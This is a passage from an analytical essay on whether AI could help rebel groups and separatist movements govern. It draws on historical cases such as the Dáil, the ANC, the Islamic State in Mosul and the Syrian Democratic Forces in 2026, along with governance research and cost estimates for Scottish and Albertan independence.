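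In Ireland, nationalists won a large majority in the 1918 election and formed their own parliament, the Dáil. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), a forerunner of the Provisional IRA, fought British forces from 1919 to 1921 without trying to hold territory. Yet the Dáil met 21 times and passed 36 decrees. It required loyal county councils to submit their minutes, sent undercover inspectors to audit them, and ran ministries from about a dozen unmarked offices in Dublin. Its arbitration courts met in barns, schools and creameries, and one sat inside the main British-controlled courts complex, disguised as a legal consultation.

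Many civilians protected this government. People attending a court in West Limerick hid their cars, and sympathetic postal workers passed the IRA so much British correspondence that the British army began sending its mail by aeroplane. Land was a long-standing grievance, and the Dáil concentrated on disputes that the British courts had neglected. But the government's supporters also used force. They locked courthouses, attacked police barracks and threatened people who took complaints to British judges, and IRA volunteers enforced the republican courts' rulings.

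The African National Congress (ANC) never securely held territory in South Africa either. From 1984 it and its allies built street committees and "people's courts" in black townships, and helped provide schooling and health care. The official councils had little support, and turnout in the 1983 local elections was below 20%. Residents often started their own committees after councillors resigned and services collapsed, and the ANC then worked with them. Where the police had local help, as in part of Cape Town's Khayelitsha township, they crushed these institutions. The ANC also struggled in KwaZulu. Inkatha, a popular Zulu movement, worked within the official system there, and its supporters helped the state drive out the ANC's institutions.

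Algeria's Groupe Islamique Armé (GIA) tried to set up a government and failed. In August 1994 its leader declared himself caliph and announced eleven ministries, but there is no evidence that the group ran schools, clinics, local councils or a police force. The Algerian state began reforming local administration that year and recruited a guard of some 50,000 men. The GIA, meanwhile, killed so many civilians that former supporters fled or joined government militias. AI could have written decrees for all eleven ministries, but few people were willing to use those ministries.

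These cases show that a group can govern without controlling territory, but they are weaker evidence about why. The IRA and the ANC deliberately damaged the state's institutions, so they caused some of the unresponsiveness that helped them. That unresponsiveness did exist before they built their own institutions, which makes it more plausible as a cause. The GIA's brutality could explain its failure even if the state had changed nothing. Two of the three movements were also fighting minority or colonial rule with wide sympathy abroad, and three cases are too few to separate these influences.

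An AI agent could read county councils' minutes and compare their accounts for a secret government, which would then not need an office full of clerks that the police could raid. When the state improves its services, the group has to offer more to compete, and AI might help it do so. But a single seized laptop could reveal every council at once. The Dáil also relied on thousands of people who knew something about its courts and didn't tell the police, and software could not replace them.

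### Drones as a substitute for fighters

If fighters are the scarce input, AI may affect fighting more than tax collection, and armed drones are the best reason to expect this. A group needs men in a village partly to keep the army out, and a cheap drone can destroy an expensive vehicle before the soldiers in it arrive. The need for skilled pilots has limited how many drones a group can use, but as AI takes over more of the flying and targeting, one operator could supervise many. Replacing fighters with drones would reduce both the wage bill and the agency problem, since drones don't defect to a better-paying commander.

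Recorded drone strikes rose 115-fold between 2018 and 2025, and 565 armed groups carried out at least one in that period. These figures come from the Institute for Economics and Peace's 2026 Global Peace Index, as cited in Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*.

The figure of 565 includes national militaries and criminal networks, and an organisation needs only one strike in eight years to be counted. State armies, especially in Ukraine, probably account for much of the growth in strikes. The figures show that many organisations can obtain a drone, but not how many rebel groups could use drones to keep an army out of a district for a year.

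AI may also let groups fight with fewer men in each operation. According to Vision of Humanity, ISWAP had lost many men in attacks by forces of 200, and a former member said the group switched to smaller, more closely coordinated units because of advice from AI. The group's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, which is consistent with his account, but the increase could have other causes.

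The made-up movement from the first section, with 20 clerks and 100 fighters, can show what drones might add. It needs ten fighters for each village. Suppose that four of them keep the army out and the other six patrol, guard the court and collect taxes. If drones do all the work of the four, the movement can govern

100/6 ≈ 16 villages

instead of 10, whereas doubling its clerks added none. But further drones wouldn't take it past 16 unless they could also do some of the work of the other six.

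That work is harder to automate. A drone can destroy a truck, but it can't inspect the cargo, arrest a thief or guard a witness's house overnight. It can kill an informer only if somebody has identified him, and it can't protect the group's own informers from soldiers. In Kalyvas's terms, drones increase a group's power to punish but don't add much to the protection that makes people cooperate.

The strongest objection is that threats alone can raise money. Drivers pay al-Shabaab largely because they fear attack, and drones might let a group threaten traffic on roads it doesn't hold. The group would still have to know who had paid. It would collect nothing more from a truck it destroyed, and traders might switch routes or ask the army for an escort. A group could make money this way for a while, but this would be a protection racket, and residents would still have nobody to settle their disputes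 or police their streets.

Drones could still contribute to state fragmentation. If they make a district too dangerous for government officials to enter, the state loses control of it even if the rebels can't govern there. Forecasts of drones' effects therefore need to distinguish between the state losing control and rebels gaining it.

### What happened in north-east Syria in 2026

The Kurdish-led administration of north-east Syria had drones, oil and extensive institutions, but lost most of its territory within about a day. Kurdish forces took over Kurdish-majority areas after Assad's troops withdrew in 2012. According to The Irish Times' *Global Briefing* (2026), the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF) then fought the Islamic State with American support and came to control almost a third of Syria. Their civilian Autonomous Administration reopened schools, supplied water and electricity, regulated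 food and medical prices, and set up communal councils.

After Assad fell in December 2024, the SDF and the new government agreed in principle to merge their institutions, but they spent 2025 arguing about how. Fighting broke out in Aleppo in January 2026 and spread east. Lister (2026), in *Integration or conflict in northeastern Syria?*, estimates that the SDF lost about 80% of its territory on 17 and 18 January as its Arab fighters, who made up 65 to 70% of its force, defected to the government. *Offensive against SDF January 18* describes mass desertions from the first skirmishes.

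As the army advanced, residents of Arab-majority towns rose up, and Arab members of both the Autonomous Administration and the SDF changed sides, according to *Preventing Further Escalation in Syria's North East*. Syria in Transition reports that many of the administration's Arab employees spent January at home, waiting to see what would happen. The administration presumably still had its registers and procedures, but in much of its territory it no longer had people who would act on them.

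A week before the collapse, Al-Tamimi (2026) explained in *Why Arab Tribes Haven't Defected From the Syrian Democratic Forces* that many locals were still working with the SDF because they thought staying put gave them the best chance of a role in whatever came next. He added that the local military councils probably wouldn't fight for the SDF if Damascus launched a serious offensive. This is close to Kalyvas's account of cooperation, except that people were responding to the control they expected as well as the control they saw.

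The SDF's appeal to Arabs had also weakened. Dareen Khalifa of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, told The New Arab's *Syria Insight* (2026) that Arabs had supported the SDF mainly because they preferred it to Assad. After he fell, many wanted a central state and resented what they saw as Kurdish domination, though Khalifa thinks the real problem was a party that trusted only its own members. By Lister's count, the SDF had detained more than 900 Arab men for expressing support for the government, mostly over Facebook posts. Some had only "liked" a post or kept a photo of al-Sharaa on their phone. AI could find many more such people, but the SDF's problem was how many there were, and arresting more of them would hardly have made the rest loyal.

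American policy mattered at least as much. The United States had been the SDF's main backer, but by January its envoy said the group's role as a partner against the Islamic State had "largely expired". Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Developments in Northeastern Syria* concludes that loyalty to the SDF had depended more on outside backing and local calculations than on political commitment. The two causes are hard to separate, because losing American protection gave Arab commanders a good reason to revise their calculations.

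The defeat then removed most of the administration's income. Oil had supplied 77% of the SDF's revenue, according to research that Lister cites, and the government captured 10 of the SDF's 13 large oil and gas facilities in ten days. Even if AI had doubled the SDF's other income, the extra money would have equalled only about 30% of its oil revenue. Lister thinks the SDF could not have remained viable without a foreign patron to replace the lost oil money.

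The SDF reportedly launched more than 40 suicide-drone strikes on military and civilian targets between 24 and 26 January, after it had lost Raqqa and Deir az-Zor, but it didn't recover either province. A larger and more autonomous fleet might have slowed the army's columns. But the SDF was also losing its own Arab units and the towns they held, and it couldn't have regained those towns' cooperation by bombing them.

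The defections could be the best argument for replacing fighters with drones, since a force that is two-thirds drones can't lose two-thirds of its strength when one community changes sides. With such a force, the SDF might have kept more of its firepower and perhaps the oil fields. But it would still have had to govern Arab towns whose residents wanted it to leave, with even fewer local supporters.

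Poor services may also have cost the SDF support. On 20 January, two days after the government took control, Raqqa had electricity for 24 hours for the first time in more than a decade. Ayman Abdel Nour, a Syrian political consultant, told The New Arab that the SDF had developed no infrastructure in eight or nine years of rule. AI might have helped its engineers plan repairs, so greater administrative capacity could have had some effect on loyalty. But services had been poor for years, so the offensive and the change in American policy fit the timing of the collapse much better.

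The administration lasted longer in Kurdish-majority areas, where the SDF had more support. Since the same organisation governed Arab and Kurdish areas, differences in clerical skill are unlikely to explain this. However, the government chose not to attack Kurdish areas, partly because of American pressure, so local loyalty may not explain it either. Abdel Nour claims that Hasakah would have fallen in an hour if Washington hadn't intervened.

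Xinhua's *Syria's Kurdish-led group announces dissolution* (2026) reports that the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, announced the end of both the force and the Autonomous Administration on 25 August. Arthur Quesnay, a researcher at Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne University, told Sheikh Ali and Lin in *How far has the Kurdish-led group's integration into Syrian state gone?* (2026) that the administration's checkpoints and salary system were still operating in parts of Hasakah province. He thought it much easier to absorb individuals than to merge two very different systems. AI could help merge them by matching job grades, payrolls and personnel files.

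The Kurdish-led administration had no power to decide which of its institutions would survive. By mid-November the Syrian government had approved only two of the eight colleges of Rojava University, which the administration had founded, according to McKeever (2026), in *This Week in Northern Syria [44.2026]*. Officials advised students already accepted by the other six to apply for vacant places at state universities.

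## Why civilians obey

Arab residents of north-east Syria lived under the Kurdish-led administration for years, and then many turned against it within days. Their earlier obedience had revealed little about what they thought of it.

People may obey an armed group because they fear punishment, want a benefit such as a working court, or believe the group has a right to rule. An outsider can rarely tell these motives apart. *Perspectives on the rebel social contract* (Revkin and Ahram, 2020) gives the example of Ugandan peasants who seemed to help rebel troops freely. The rebels took this as proof of their popularity, but Nelson Kasfir, the political scientist who studied them, thought most of the peasants felt some coercion.

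The difference matters to the group because fear makes people obey only where someone may be watching. Lafta, Cetorelli and Burnham report in *Living in Mosul during the time of ISIS and the military liberation* that an estimated 1,500 Islamic State fighters seized the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014. The city had well over a million residents, so each fighter would have had to watch more than 600 of them.

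In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), the political scientist Margaret Levi describes most tax payment as "quasi-voluntary". People choose to pay, but the ruler can punish evaders it catches. They pay willingly when they think the ruler keeps its side of the bargain and other people are paying too, since they would feel foolish paying a tax that their neighbours dodge.

A simple made-up formula puts the three motives together. A household pays a tax T if

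pF + B + D ≥ T

where p is the chance of being caught, F is the fine, B is the value of any services it would lose by not paying, and D is what it will pay because it thinks it owes the money. Levi's two conditions work through D. Suppose the tax is 10, the fine is 40, the chance of being caught is 10% and the household would lose services worth 1. Fear contributes 4 and benefit contributes 1, so D has to be at least 5. If AI matches payments to households and raises the chance of being caught to 25%, fear alone contributes 10, and the group no longer needs anyone to think it deserves the money.

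AI could also raise D by helping a group publish monthly accounts of how many households had paid and what it had bought with the money. These are the two things Levi's taxpayers want to know, but they would have to believe the accounts for D to rise.

Harsher punishment can lower D. Agneman (2022) used an experiment to measure how readily residents of Meta, a conflict-ridden part of Colombia, disobeyed armed actors. Victims of the conflict were significantly more likely than other participants to disobey the main insurgent group, but no more likely to disobey the army. An experiment can't reproduce the threat of a gunman, so it probably understates the effect of fear. Still, the result suggests violence can leave people looking for a safe chance to disobey.

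### When communities accept rebel rule

In *Rebelocracy*, the political scientist Ana Arjona describes two Colombian villages, less than two kilometres apart, that the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC) controlled for about twelve years but ruled very differently. In one, which she calls Librea, the FARC settled every dispute, handled divorces and inheritances, and set a curfew. In the other, Zama, residents followed some FARC orders, such as not talking to the army, but their own leaders kept judging disputes and running meetings. One resident told Arjona, "They didn't rule us."

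Arjona attributes the difference to what each side could threaten. A group that expects to stay wants to control as much of local life as it can. Where a village has an effective and respected way of settling disputes, residents can organise against the group, so it accepts less control. Where local institutions are weak or discredited, residents are unlikely to resist together, and the group takes over. A group that is undisciplined or fighting rivals for the area cares more about immediate gains and tends to produce disorder.

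She tested this by reconstructing the history of 74 Colombian communities. Villages with good institutions may also differ from others in wealth, past political organising or other ways, so the effect of the institutions is hard to isolate. But comparing neighbouring villages does rule out explanations based only on the character of the armed group.

*Civilian Resistance to Rebel Governance* (2014) adds that when a group limits itself to public order and taxes, people tend to oppose particular rules without demanding that it leave. When it tries to govern more than that, communities with good institutions are more likely to reject its rule altogether. AI would make it easier for a group to govern more. A group that used AI to offer land registration and family courts might gain authority in Librea but provoke a revolt in Zama.

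Florea and Malejacq make a similar distinction between the supply of rebel governance and the demand for it. Groups supply governance to extract resources, outdo rivals, impress foreigners and strengthen their hand in negotiations. Demand depends on what residents think of the state and on whether the rebels fit their values, identity and preferred way of running things:

| The state, as residents see it | Demand if the rebels fit | Demand if they don't |
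|---|---|---|
| Works and treats people fairly | None | None |
| Has failed or collapsed | High | Moderate, or none if residents can organise themselves |
| Preys on them or discriminates | High | Moderate, or none if the rebels seem worse |
| Has barely reached the area | High if residents reject only some kinds of central authority | None, and probably resistance |

Somaliland is their example of high demand after a state collapsed. In May 1991 the Somali National Movement consulted clan elders, who wanted institutions, and began building them. Idlib is their example of no demand, because residents repeatedly protested against HTS.

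Demand is hard to observe, as Florea and Malejacq admit, and this weakens the scheme. If the only evidence that people in Idlib didn't want HTS is that they resisted it, lack of demand can't also explain the resistance. The distinction between supply and demand is still useful for thinking about AI, which would mostly make it easier for a group to supply government and would not make residents want it.

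### Staying in Mosul

Services might create that demand if people judge rulers by results. Mara Revkin, who studies how insurgents govern, tested this in Mosul after Iraqi forces retook the city from the Islamic State in 2017. She surveyed residents door to door, including both people who had stayed under the group's rule and people who had left and returned, and interviewed some of each at length. The World's *Civilian decisions in conflict* (2020) summarises her findings. The Islamic State let people move in and out during its first months, yet three-quarters of the population was still there after eight months. Most of those surveyed who had left waited until 2015 to do so, at least six months after the fighters arrived.

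Those who stayed tended to think that the group governed better than the Iraqi state had. They were more likely than those who left to call its taxes and services fairer. One school administrator said they had never seen the city so clean. But almost everyone who left did so largely out of fear, and many who stayed feared that leaving would be more dangerous.

The survey could reach only leavers who had returned, so it missed those who never came back, probably including many Christians and other minorities whom the group persecuted. People who stayed might also have remembered the services more fondly to justify staying. The finding that experience of government affected who stayed is still plausible, because fear was common to stayers and leavers.

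Civilians who stayed under Islamic State rule did not always obey it. For *How ordinary Iraqis resisted the Islamic State*, Svensson, Hall and colleagues surveyed 1,022 people in 2018 who had been living in Mosul when the group took it. The vast majority said the group had improved governance in several ways. Yet 62% reported withholding cooperation, for example by not paying taxes, avoiding its courts or withdrawing from its schools. About 83% reported smaller acts of defiance, such as smoking or skipping compulsory prayers, and 22% reported open resistance, though only 6% had joined a demonstration.

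Some of these people may have just wanted a cigarette. Respondents also had reason to exaggerate their non-cooperation, since the Iraqi government was harshly punishing suspected supporters of the group. However, people trying to look like opponents would be unlikely to have praised the group's governance, and respondents entered their answers privately on a device. Even if half of the reported non-cooperation were invented, nearly a third of residents would still have withheld some cooperation.

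In terms of the formula, the Islamic State raised B much more than D. A Washington Institute poll analysis, published while the group still held Mosul, also found that most residents rejected it. Its local support was growing, but the analysis concluded that this was less because of its governance than because residents distrusted the Iraqi government, army and politicians and had no reliable alternative.

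A survey experiment in Colombia provides better evidence on cause and effect. In *Out-Competing Rivals*, De Bruin, Levy and colleagues (2025) asked nearly 2,400 people in 54 municipalities where several armed groups compete to judge hypothetical groups with varying features. People thought better of groups that provided services, limited violence, respected community norms and involved local leaders in decisions. But De Bruin and colleagues describe these effects as making judgements "less negative", which is weaker than believing that a group has a right to rule. People's opinions of a hypothetical group may also differ from their opinions of one they live under.

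People may also thank the wrong provider. Florea and Malejacq report that in Ndélé, a town in the Central African Republic, an international charity provided the hospital care, and a rebel group posted guards there to get some of the credit. If AI improves a clinic, patients could credit the nurse, the charity that supplied the laptop or the model's developer before they credit the rebels.

### Rebel courts

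A court may do more for a rebel group's authority than a clinic does, because someone who brings a dispute to a rebel judge is asking the group to decide what is right. A patient can accept treatment without accepting the people who run the clinic.

One man from Aleppo told Revkin that his cousin joined the Islamic State after its court quickly settled a land dispute that had dragged on for decades. The court ruled against the cousin's aunt, but the speed and fairness of the process impressed him. This fits the psychologist Tom Tyler's research on courts and police, which found that people accept unfavourable decisions more readily when they think the procedure was fair.

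Revkin and Ahram treat complaints as better evidence of acceptance than obedience is, because complaining makes little sense unless someone might listen. In Raqqa, an Islamic State policeman reportedly lost his job after a nurse complained to the court that he had hit her. In Deir Ezzor, a court sentenced an epileptic man to death for blasphemy, then came under pressure to reconsider when 100 people signed a petition and doctors testified that his illness had caused the remarks. In al-Bab, the group executed a traffic policeman for extorting money from residents.

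These are anecdotes from social media and a small number of interviews, and the group could have used corruption charges to remove people it disliked. Revkin and Ahram conclude that most civilians complied for practical reasons, especially survival. Despite the group's quick courts, support seems to have fallen as repression increased, services broke down and leaders failed to discipline their men.

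An experiment after Colombia's peace deal with the FARC tested whether other authorities could take over this role. *Preventing Rebel Resurgence after Civil War* (Blair, Moscoso-Rojas and colleagues) evaluated ComunPaz, an inexpensive programme that helped state and community authorities work together on security and justice in areas the FARC had once dominated. The programme improved how local disputes were settled and increased trust in some state institutions. It also seems to have reduced reliance on armed groups. This suggests that part of a rebel court's authority comes from the lack of a decent alternative. A government or village council that used AI to clear its backlog of cases could therefore weaken the rebels' courts without using force.

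### Would a decision by AI count as a ruling?

An AI system could decide a simple land case in minutes and apply the same rule to a commander's cousin as to anyone else. If people went to the Islamic State's courts for speed and consistency, they might accept an AI's decisions, though research in peaceful countries suggests they would still want a human involved.

Starke and Lünich (2020) asked 572 Germans about different ways of deciding the European Union's budget. When an algorithm only advised politicians, respondents rated the process and the results about as highly as when politicians decided alone. When the algorithm decided by itself, they tended to see the decision as illegitimate. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) found that Americans considered human judges fairer than AI judges in imagined cases, but that the gap shrank when the AI gave people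 a hearing and its decisions were easier to understand.

More recent evidence supports this. *How do people feel about AI?* (Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, 2025) surveyed 3,513 people in the United Kingdom, and most said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal against its decisions. In an appeal, a person with authority usually reviews the case.

None of these studies surveyed people living under an armed group, whose answers could differ for two reasons. German respondents compared the algorithm with an elected government, whereas a farmer in a war zone may compare it with a judge who takes bribes or a commander who settles disputes according to his mood, and might well prefer the algorithm. But British respondents can assume that courts and regulators protect their right to appeal, while an appeal in a rebel court goes to the same group that introduced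 the software.

Many rebel judges also claim authority on grounds other than accuracy. An Islamic State judge claimed to apply God's law, and a village elder speaks for a community that has known him for decades. An AI system might know more religious law than the judge and more local precedent than the elder, but the losing side could still ask what gave it the right to decide. Rebel groups will therefore probably use AI to prepare cases, as they could for the two brothers' field, and leave the ruling to a judge people already respect. The Colombian finding about involving local leaders partly supports this, though it concerned armed groups' decisions in general and not AI.

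### Needing civilians less

AI could make civilians' consent less valuable to rulers. Rulers often bargain with people because they need taxes, soldiers or clerical work from them. As AI takes over more of this work, rulers have less reason to bargain. Software may also carry out a cruel order that soldiers or clerks could refuse. Writers on AI risk make this argument about governments in general and call the process gradual disempowerment. They compare it with oil states, whose rulers can ignore citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

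Weinstein's research on rebel recruitment suggests that groups whose easy money attracted opportunists treated civilians worse than groups that depended on local people for food and shelter. An AI-equipped group with a gold mine and a fleet of drones could need civilians even less than the groups he studied.

Outside help can increase or reduce rebel governance, depending on its form. Money, weapons and training from abroad can increase it, as in Florea's de facto states, according to research by Reyko Huang and Patricia Sullivan that Florea and Malejacq cite. Direct intervention by foreign troops can reduce it, because the group no longer needs local support. An AI system that does a clerk's work could increase governance as foreign money can, while drones that replace local recruits could reduce it as foreign troops can.

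The usual reply is that an armed group will always need civilians for information, shelter and recruits. Information is the most important because it also determines how well threats work. In the earlier example, AI raised the chance of catching a household that didn't pay from 10% to 25%. If neighbours stop telling the collector who has sold a cow or who is hiding a harvest, the chance could fall to 5%. Fear would then contribute only 2 towards a tax of 10, less than before the group had AI.

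This reply is convincing for a group that hides among civilians, because one informer can destroy the group and an AI system can't give its fighters a place to hide. The reply is weaker for a group that openly holds a town and controls its phone network and payment app, because that group can learn a lot about residents without asking them. It would also need fewer recruits if it used drones for more of its fighting. Its remaining reason to treat residents well might be that they could leave, but this may not matter to a group that gets its income from a mine.

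Easy money doesn't determine how a group behaves, though. Arjona points out that one group often treats neighbouring communities very differently, which its overall wealth can't explain. The FARC, for example, treated Zama and Librea differently even though it had the same money in both. If her account is right, communities that can organise could keep some bargaining power even against a group with AI, because they can still make themselves harder to rule.

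### Promises rebels can't easily break

Loyle and colleagues argue that a rebel group can gain authority by giving up some of its power. Rebels sometimes hold elections they might lose, punish their own soldiers or let the Red Cross visit their prisoners. About half of the groups that the charity Geneva Call approached signed a commitment not to use landmines. Research that Loyle and colleagues cite found that groups that held elections were less likely to commit sexual violence against civilians, although this may only be because disciplined groups are more likely to hold elections.

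These limits help because a ruler's promises, like those between rebel allies, mean little if nobody can enforce them. If a commander can raise the tax whenever he likes, a farmer has little reason to plant a crop that takes three years to bear fruit. The farmer may plant it if the commander can't easily change the rate, and the group then has more to tax. But the limits may be only for show, as Loyle and colleagues acknowledge.

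AI records could make it easier to tell. If a group published its tax rates and land-dispute rules, and gave every household a copy of each payment or judgment that concerned it, outsiders could run the same kind of AI audit that leaders might use on their own collectors and judges. They might report, for example, that judges rule against fighters in only 2% of cases. If the court used an open-weight model, a village teacher with a decent laptop could give that model the same facts and check whether it reached the same decision.

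The records would have to be kept outside the group's control, because its officials could change them if they held the only copy. A clever AI system would also make false accounts easier to produce. Copies held by villagers, religious leaders or a charity would be harder to falsify, but keeping them would put those people in more danger. A list of everyone who had complained about a commander would be useful to that commander, and to the army if it captured the village.

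Even a perfect record would only show that the group had broken its promise. Somebody would still have to punish it. Residents could do this where they can organise, as in Zama. In places like Librea, the pressure would have to come from elsewhere, such as an aid agency that stops work when fighters take a share of the food. A group with no interest in aid or foreign approval could ignore the AI's report and keep breaking its promises.

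## Turning a separatist region into a recognised state

A separatist movement needs foreign approval because it wants recognition, whereas a militia with a gold mine can do without it. The movement also has to replace whatever the home state provided, from passports to a central bank. If AI makes these services cheaper to provide, small states become more affordable, and a well-known economic model gives a rough estimate of how many more to expect.

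### Why cheaper government favours smaller states

In *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997), the economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore treat the size of countries as a trade-off. Larger countries spread the fixed costs of government over more taxpayers, but smaller ones can give people policies closer to what they want because their residents differ less from one another.

The model places the world's people evenly along a line from 0 to 1. A person's position stands for both where he lives and what he wants from government, so people far from the capital also tend to disagree with it. N countries of equal length divide the line between them, and each has its government in the middle. There are three other terms:

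- k is the fixed cost of one government, which is the same however many people it serves.
- g is the value of public goods to someone at no distance from the government.
- a is the cost of distance. At distance d, public goods are worth only g(1 − ad).

Each country has length 1/N, so its most remote residents are 1/(2N) from the government and the average resident is 1/(4N) away. Leaving out private income, which borders don't affect in the basic model, total welfare is

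W = g(1 − a/(4N)) − kN

One more country brings people closer to their governments, which is worth about ga/(4N²), and costs k. The efficient number of countries is the one at which these are equal:

N = ½√(ga/k)

Alesina and Spolaore get a different result when people set borders by majority vote:

N = √(ga/(2k))

This is 41% more countries than the efficient number. People near the borders cause the excess. They pay the same tax as everyone else in their country but live twice as far from the government as the average resident, so they want smaller countries than a planner would choose. Lower taxes for remote regions could fix this if the majority at the centre were willing to pay for them.

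The table starts from ga = 400 and k = 1. It assumes that administration makes up 20% of k, with the rest going on things like an army, embassies and a parliament.

| Case | k | Efficient number | Number set by vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.0 | 10.0 | 14.1 |
| AI halves the cost of administration | 0.9 | 10.5 | 14.9 |
| AI makes administration free | 0.8 | 11.2 | 15.8 |
| The whole fixed cost halves | 0.5 | 14.1 | 20.0 |

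Halving k raises N by 41%, whichever formula applies. But if AI halves only the cost of administration, k falls by 10% and N rises by 5.4%. The United Nations has 193 members, so a 5.4% increase would mean about ten more states. Even if administration cost nothing, N would rise by only 12%.

The 20% figure is a guess, and a government that buys little defence would spend a larger share on administration. AI could also reduce a, for instance if a distant capital used it to serve people in their own language and adapt its rules to local conditions. A 10% fall in a would exactly cancel a 10% fall in k.

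The model also makes separation look easier than it is. In the version with voting, a majority in each affected country has to approve a new border, but voters consider only their taxes and their distance from the government. They don't worry about losing an oil field or about which region might leave next. No country in the model inherits debts or needs foreign governments to accept its passports.

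### What Scotland and Alberta would have had to pay

Before Scotland's independence referendum in September 2014, the UK Treasury told journalists that a new Scottish state might have to spend £2.7 billion to set up its institutions. It assumed 180 public bodies at £15 million each. The £15 million figure came from research on new Whitehall departments by Patrick Dunleavy, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, and his colleagues. Dunleavy objected that the cost of a large ministry in London was a poor guide to the cost of a small Scottish agency, and that Scotland already had a government with many of the bodies it would need. He put the immediate cost at about £200 million.

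The two sides were closer than these figures suggest. The Treasury's published paper used an upper estimate of £1.5 billion, about 1% of Scotland's annual output, which it took from work on Quebec. Dunleavy later put total transition costs over a decade at between £600 million and £1.5 billion. Much of the money beyond his first £200 million would have paid for replacing computer systems that Scotland shared with the rest of the UK.

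The main items in the Scottish debate were:

| Item | Type | Estimate or position in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| New departments and agencies | Administration | About £200 million (Dunleavy) |
| Tax collection system | Administration | Up to £750 million (cited by the Treasury) |
| Benefits computer system | Administration | Up to £400 million (cited by the Treasury) |
| Currency | Negotiation with London | Scotland wanted to share the pound, and the main UK parties refused |
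| Public debt | Negotiation with London | More than £100 billion, if divided by population |
| Defence | Policy and equipment | £2.5 billion a year (Scottish government's plan) |
| Borders and trade | Negotiation with London and the EU | Terms of EU membership unknown |

AI agents could probably reduce the first three, because they write software well and a new tax office needs a lot of it. But the office would also have needed tax records held by London, so even this saving would have depended partly on London's cooperation. AI also could not have made London share its currency. Halving the Treasury's £1.5 billion estimate of set-up costs would have been a one-off saving of about £140 per resident. Scotland's share of the debt would have been more than sixty times the whole set-up cost.

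The gap was much wider in Alberta, a Canadian province that voted on separation in October 2026. The premier, Danielle Smith, who opposed separation, estimated that leaving could cost 400 billion Canadian dollars, plus up to $50 billion a year. Her total included Alberta's share of the national debt, armed forces and NATO commitments. Separatist leaders put the cost of starting a new country at no more than $5.7 billion, according to Global News. Both sides had reason to choose figures that helped their case. But even if AI had eliminated the separatists' entire $5.7 billion, Smith's $400 billion estimate would have fallen by only 1.4%.

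Alberta commissioned an independent study from the University of Calgary, which estimated that establishing a new country would cost $50 billion to $170 billion over the first five years. *Independent report released on costs of separation* (Government of Alberta, 2026) summarises the study's two scenarios. In the smooth one, Canada negotiates quickly and on terms that favour Alberta, which may keep its access to major markets and run some services more efficiently. In the difficult one, the talks drag on and trade suffers, and after 20 years Alberta's economy could be more than 16% smaller than if the province had stayed. *Separation could cost Alberta up to $170B* (Ekelund, 2026) reports that the province would take on between $208 billion and $327 billion in additional debt. The difference between those two amounts is about 21 times the separatists' figure for start-up costs.

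Running costs show a similar pattern. In Kaplan's (2026) breakdown of Alberta's share of federal services, the two main public pensions came to $14.8 billion, while collecting revenue, running courts and handling immigration together came to about $1.4 billion. Albertans already pay for all of this through federal taxes and contributions. If AI halved the cost of the three administrative services, the saving would equal less than 5% of the pension payments. Pension spending also grows with the number of pensioners, so most of it isn't part of k.

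### The home state's veto

Because London had agreed to the referendum, Scotland's debate about set-up costs could affect whether it became independent. Most home states do not agree to one. Catalonia had its own parliament, police force and tax agency when it held an independence vote in October 2017 against the orders of Spain's courts. Spain dismissed the Catalan government and ran the region from Madrid for several months, and no other country recognised the republic that the Catalan parliament had declared.

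The political scientist Ryan Griffiths explains such failures in *Secession and the Sovereignty Game* (2021). He treats United Nations membership as the goal, and finds that a region rarely gains it while its home state objects. A movement can therefore try to make the home state drop its objection, or persuade other governments to recognise the region anyway. In both cases it uses election victories, protests or violence to make its demand harder to refuse, and appeals to principles such as decolonisation, human rights or a people's right to choose.

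A separatist movement's situation largely determines which strategies it can use to seek statehood. Catalan separatists could win elections, whereas West Papuans in Indonesia have had far less opportunity to do so. New Caledonia's independence movement can invoke decolonisation because the UN lists the territory as non-self-governing. A de facto state usually concentrates on defending its borders and lobbying foreign governments.

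AI could help with much of the paperwork in campaigns for recognition. A movement with one part-time lawyer could prepare submissions to UN committees, follow debates in fifty parliaments and write to each foreign ministry in its own language. Lobbying firms charge a lot for such work, so poor movements would gain the most. But foreign ministries already know about most of these claims and reject them because of their relations with the home state or their fear of encouraging separatists elsewhere. Better paperwork doesn't change either of those reasons.

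Griffiths's earlier book, *Age of Secession* (2016), draws attention to a region's administrative status, as distinct from its ability to govern itself. A government is more willing to release a region if few others share its status, because letting it go then sets a narrower precedent. When the Soviet Union broke up, all fifteen of its union republics became recognised states. Chechnya, which ranked one level lower as an autonomous republic within Russia, did not, although some of the union republics were hardly better prepared to govern themselves. Russia fought two wars to keep Chechnya.

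### Recognition by the great powers

Under the Montevideo Convention of 1933, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. Better administration would help a movement considerably in meeting these criteria, but in practice governments have wide discretion over whom to recognise.

Bridget Coggins argues in *Power Politics and State Formation in the Twentieth Century* (2014) that the great powers largely control which movements gain recognised states. Once they recognise a new state, smaller countries tend to follow, and the new state can join international organisations and borrow from them. The great powers decide largely according to their own interests. They are more likely to recognise a movement that weakens a rival, less likely to do so if they have separatists at home, and reluctant to act without one another. Any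 permanent member of the UN Security Council can also block a new state from joining the UN. Kosovo declared independence from Serbia in 2008 and is recognised by the United States and most EU countries, but Russia's opposition keeps it out of the UN.

South Sudan and Somaliland suggest that great-power support influences which regions gain recognition, although its influence may look larger than it is if great powers favour movements that were going to win anyway. South Sudan became independent on 9 July 2011 with Sudan's consent and strong American support, and joined the UN five days later. It had very few paved roads, and most of its adults could not read. Somaliland had by then run its own government for twenty years and held several competitive elections, but no state recognised it. If recognition depended on the quality of administration, Somaliland should have gained it ahead of South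 Sudan.

How well a region is administered can still affect how governments justify decisions about its status. From 2002 the UN mission that ran Kosovo followed a policy of "standards before status", which required Kosovo to improve its courts, public service and treatment of minorities before talks on its future could start. AI could have helped draft laws and track progress towards the standards. But after deadly riots in March 2004, the foreign governments involved decided that delay was becoming dangerous, and talks began even though Kosovo had met the standards only unevenly.

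### Governing for years without recognition

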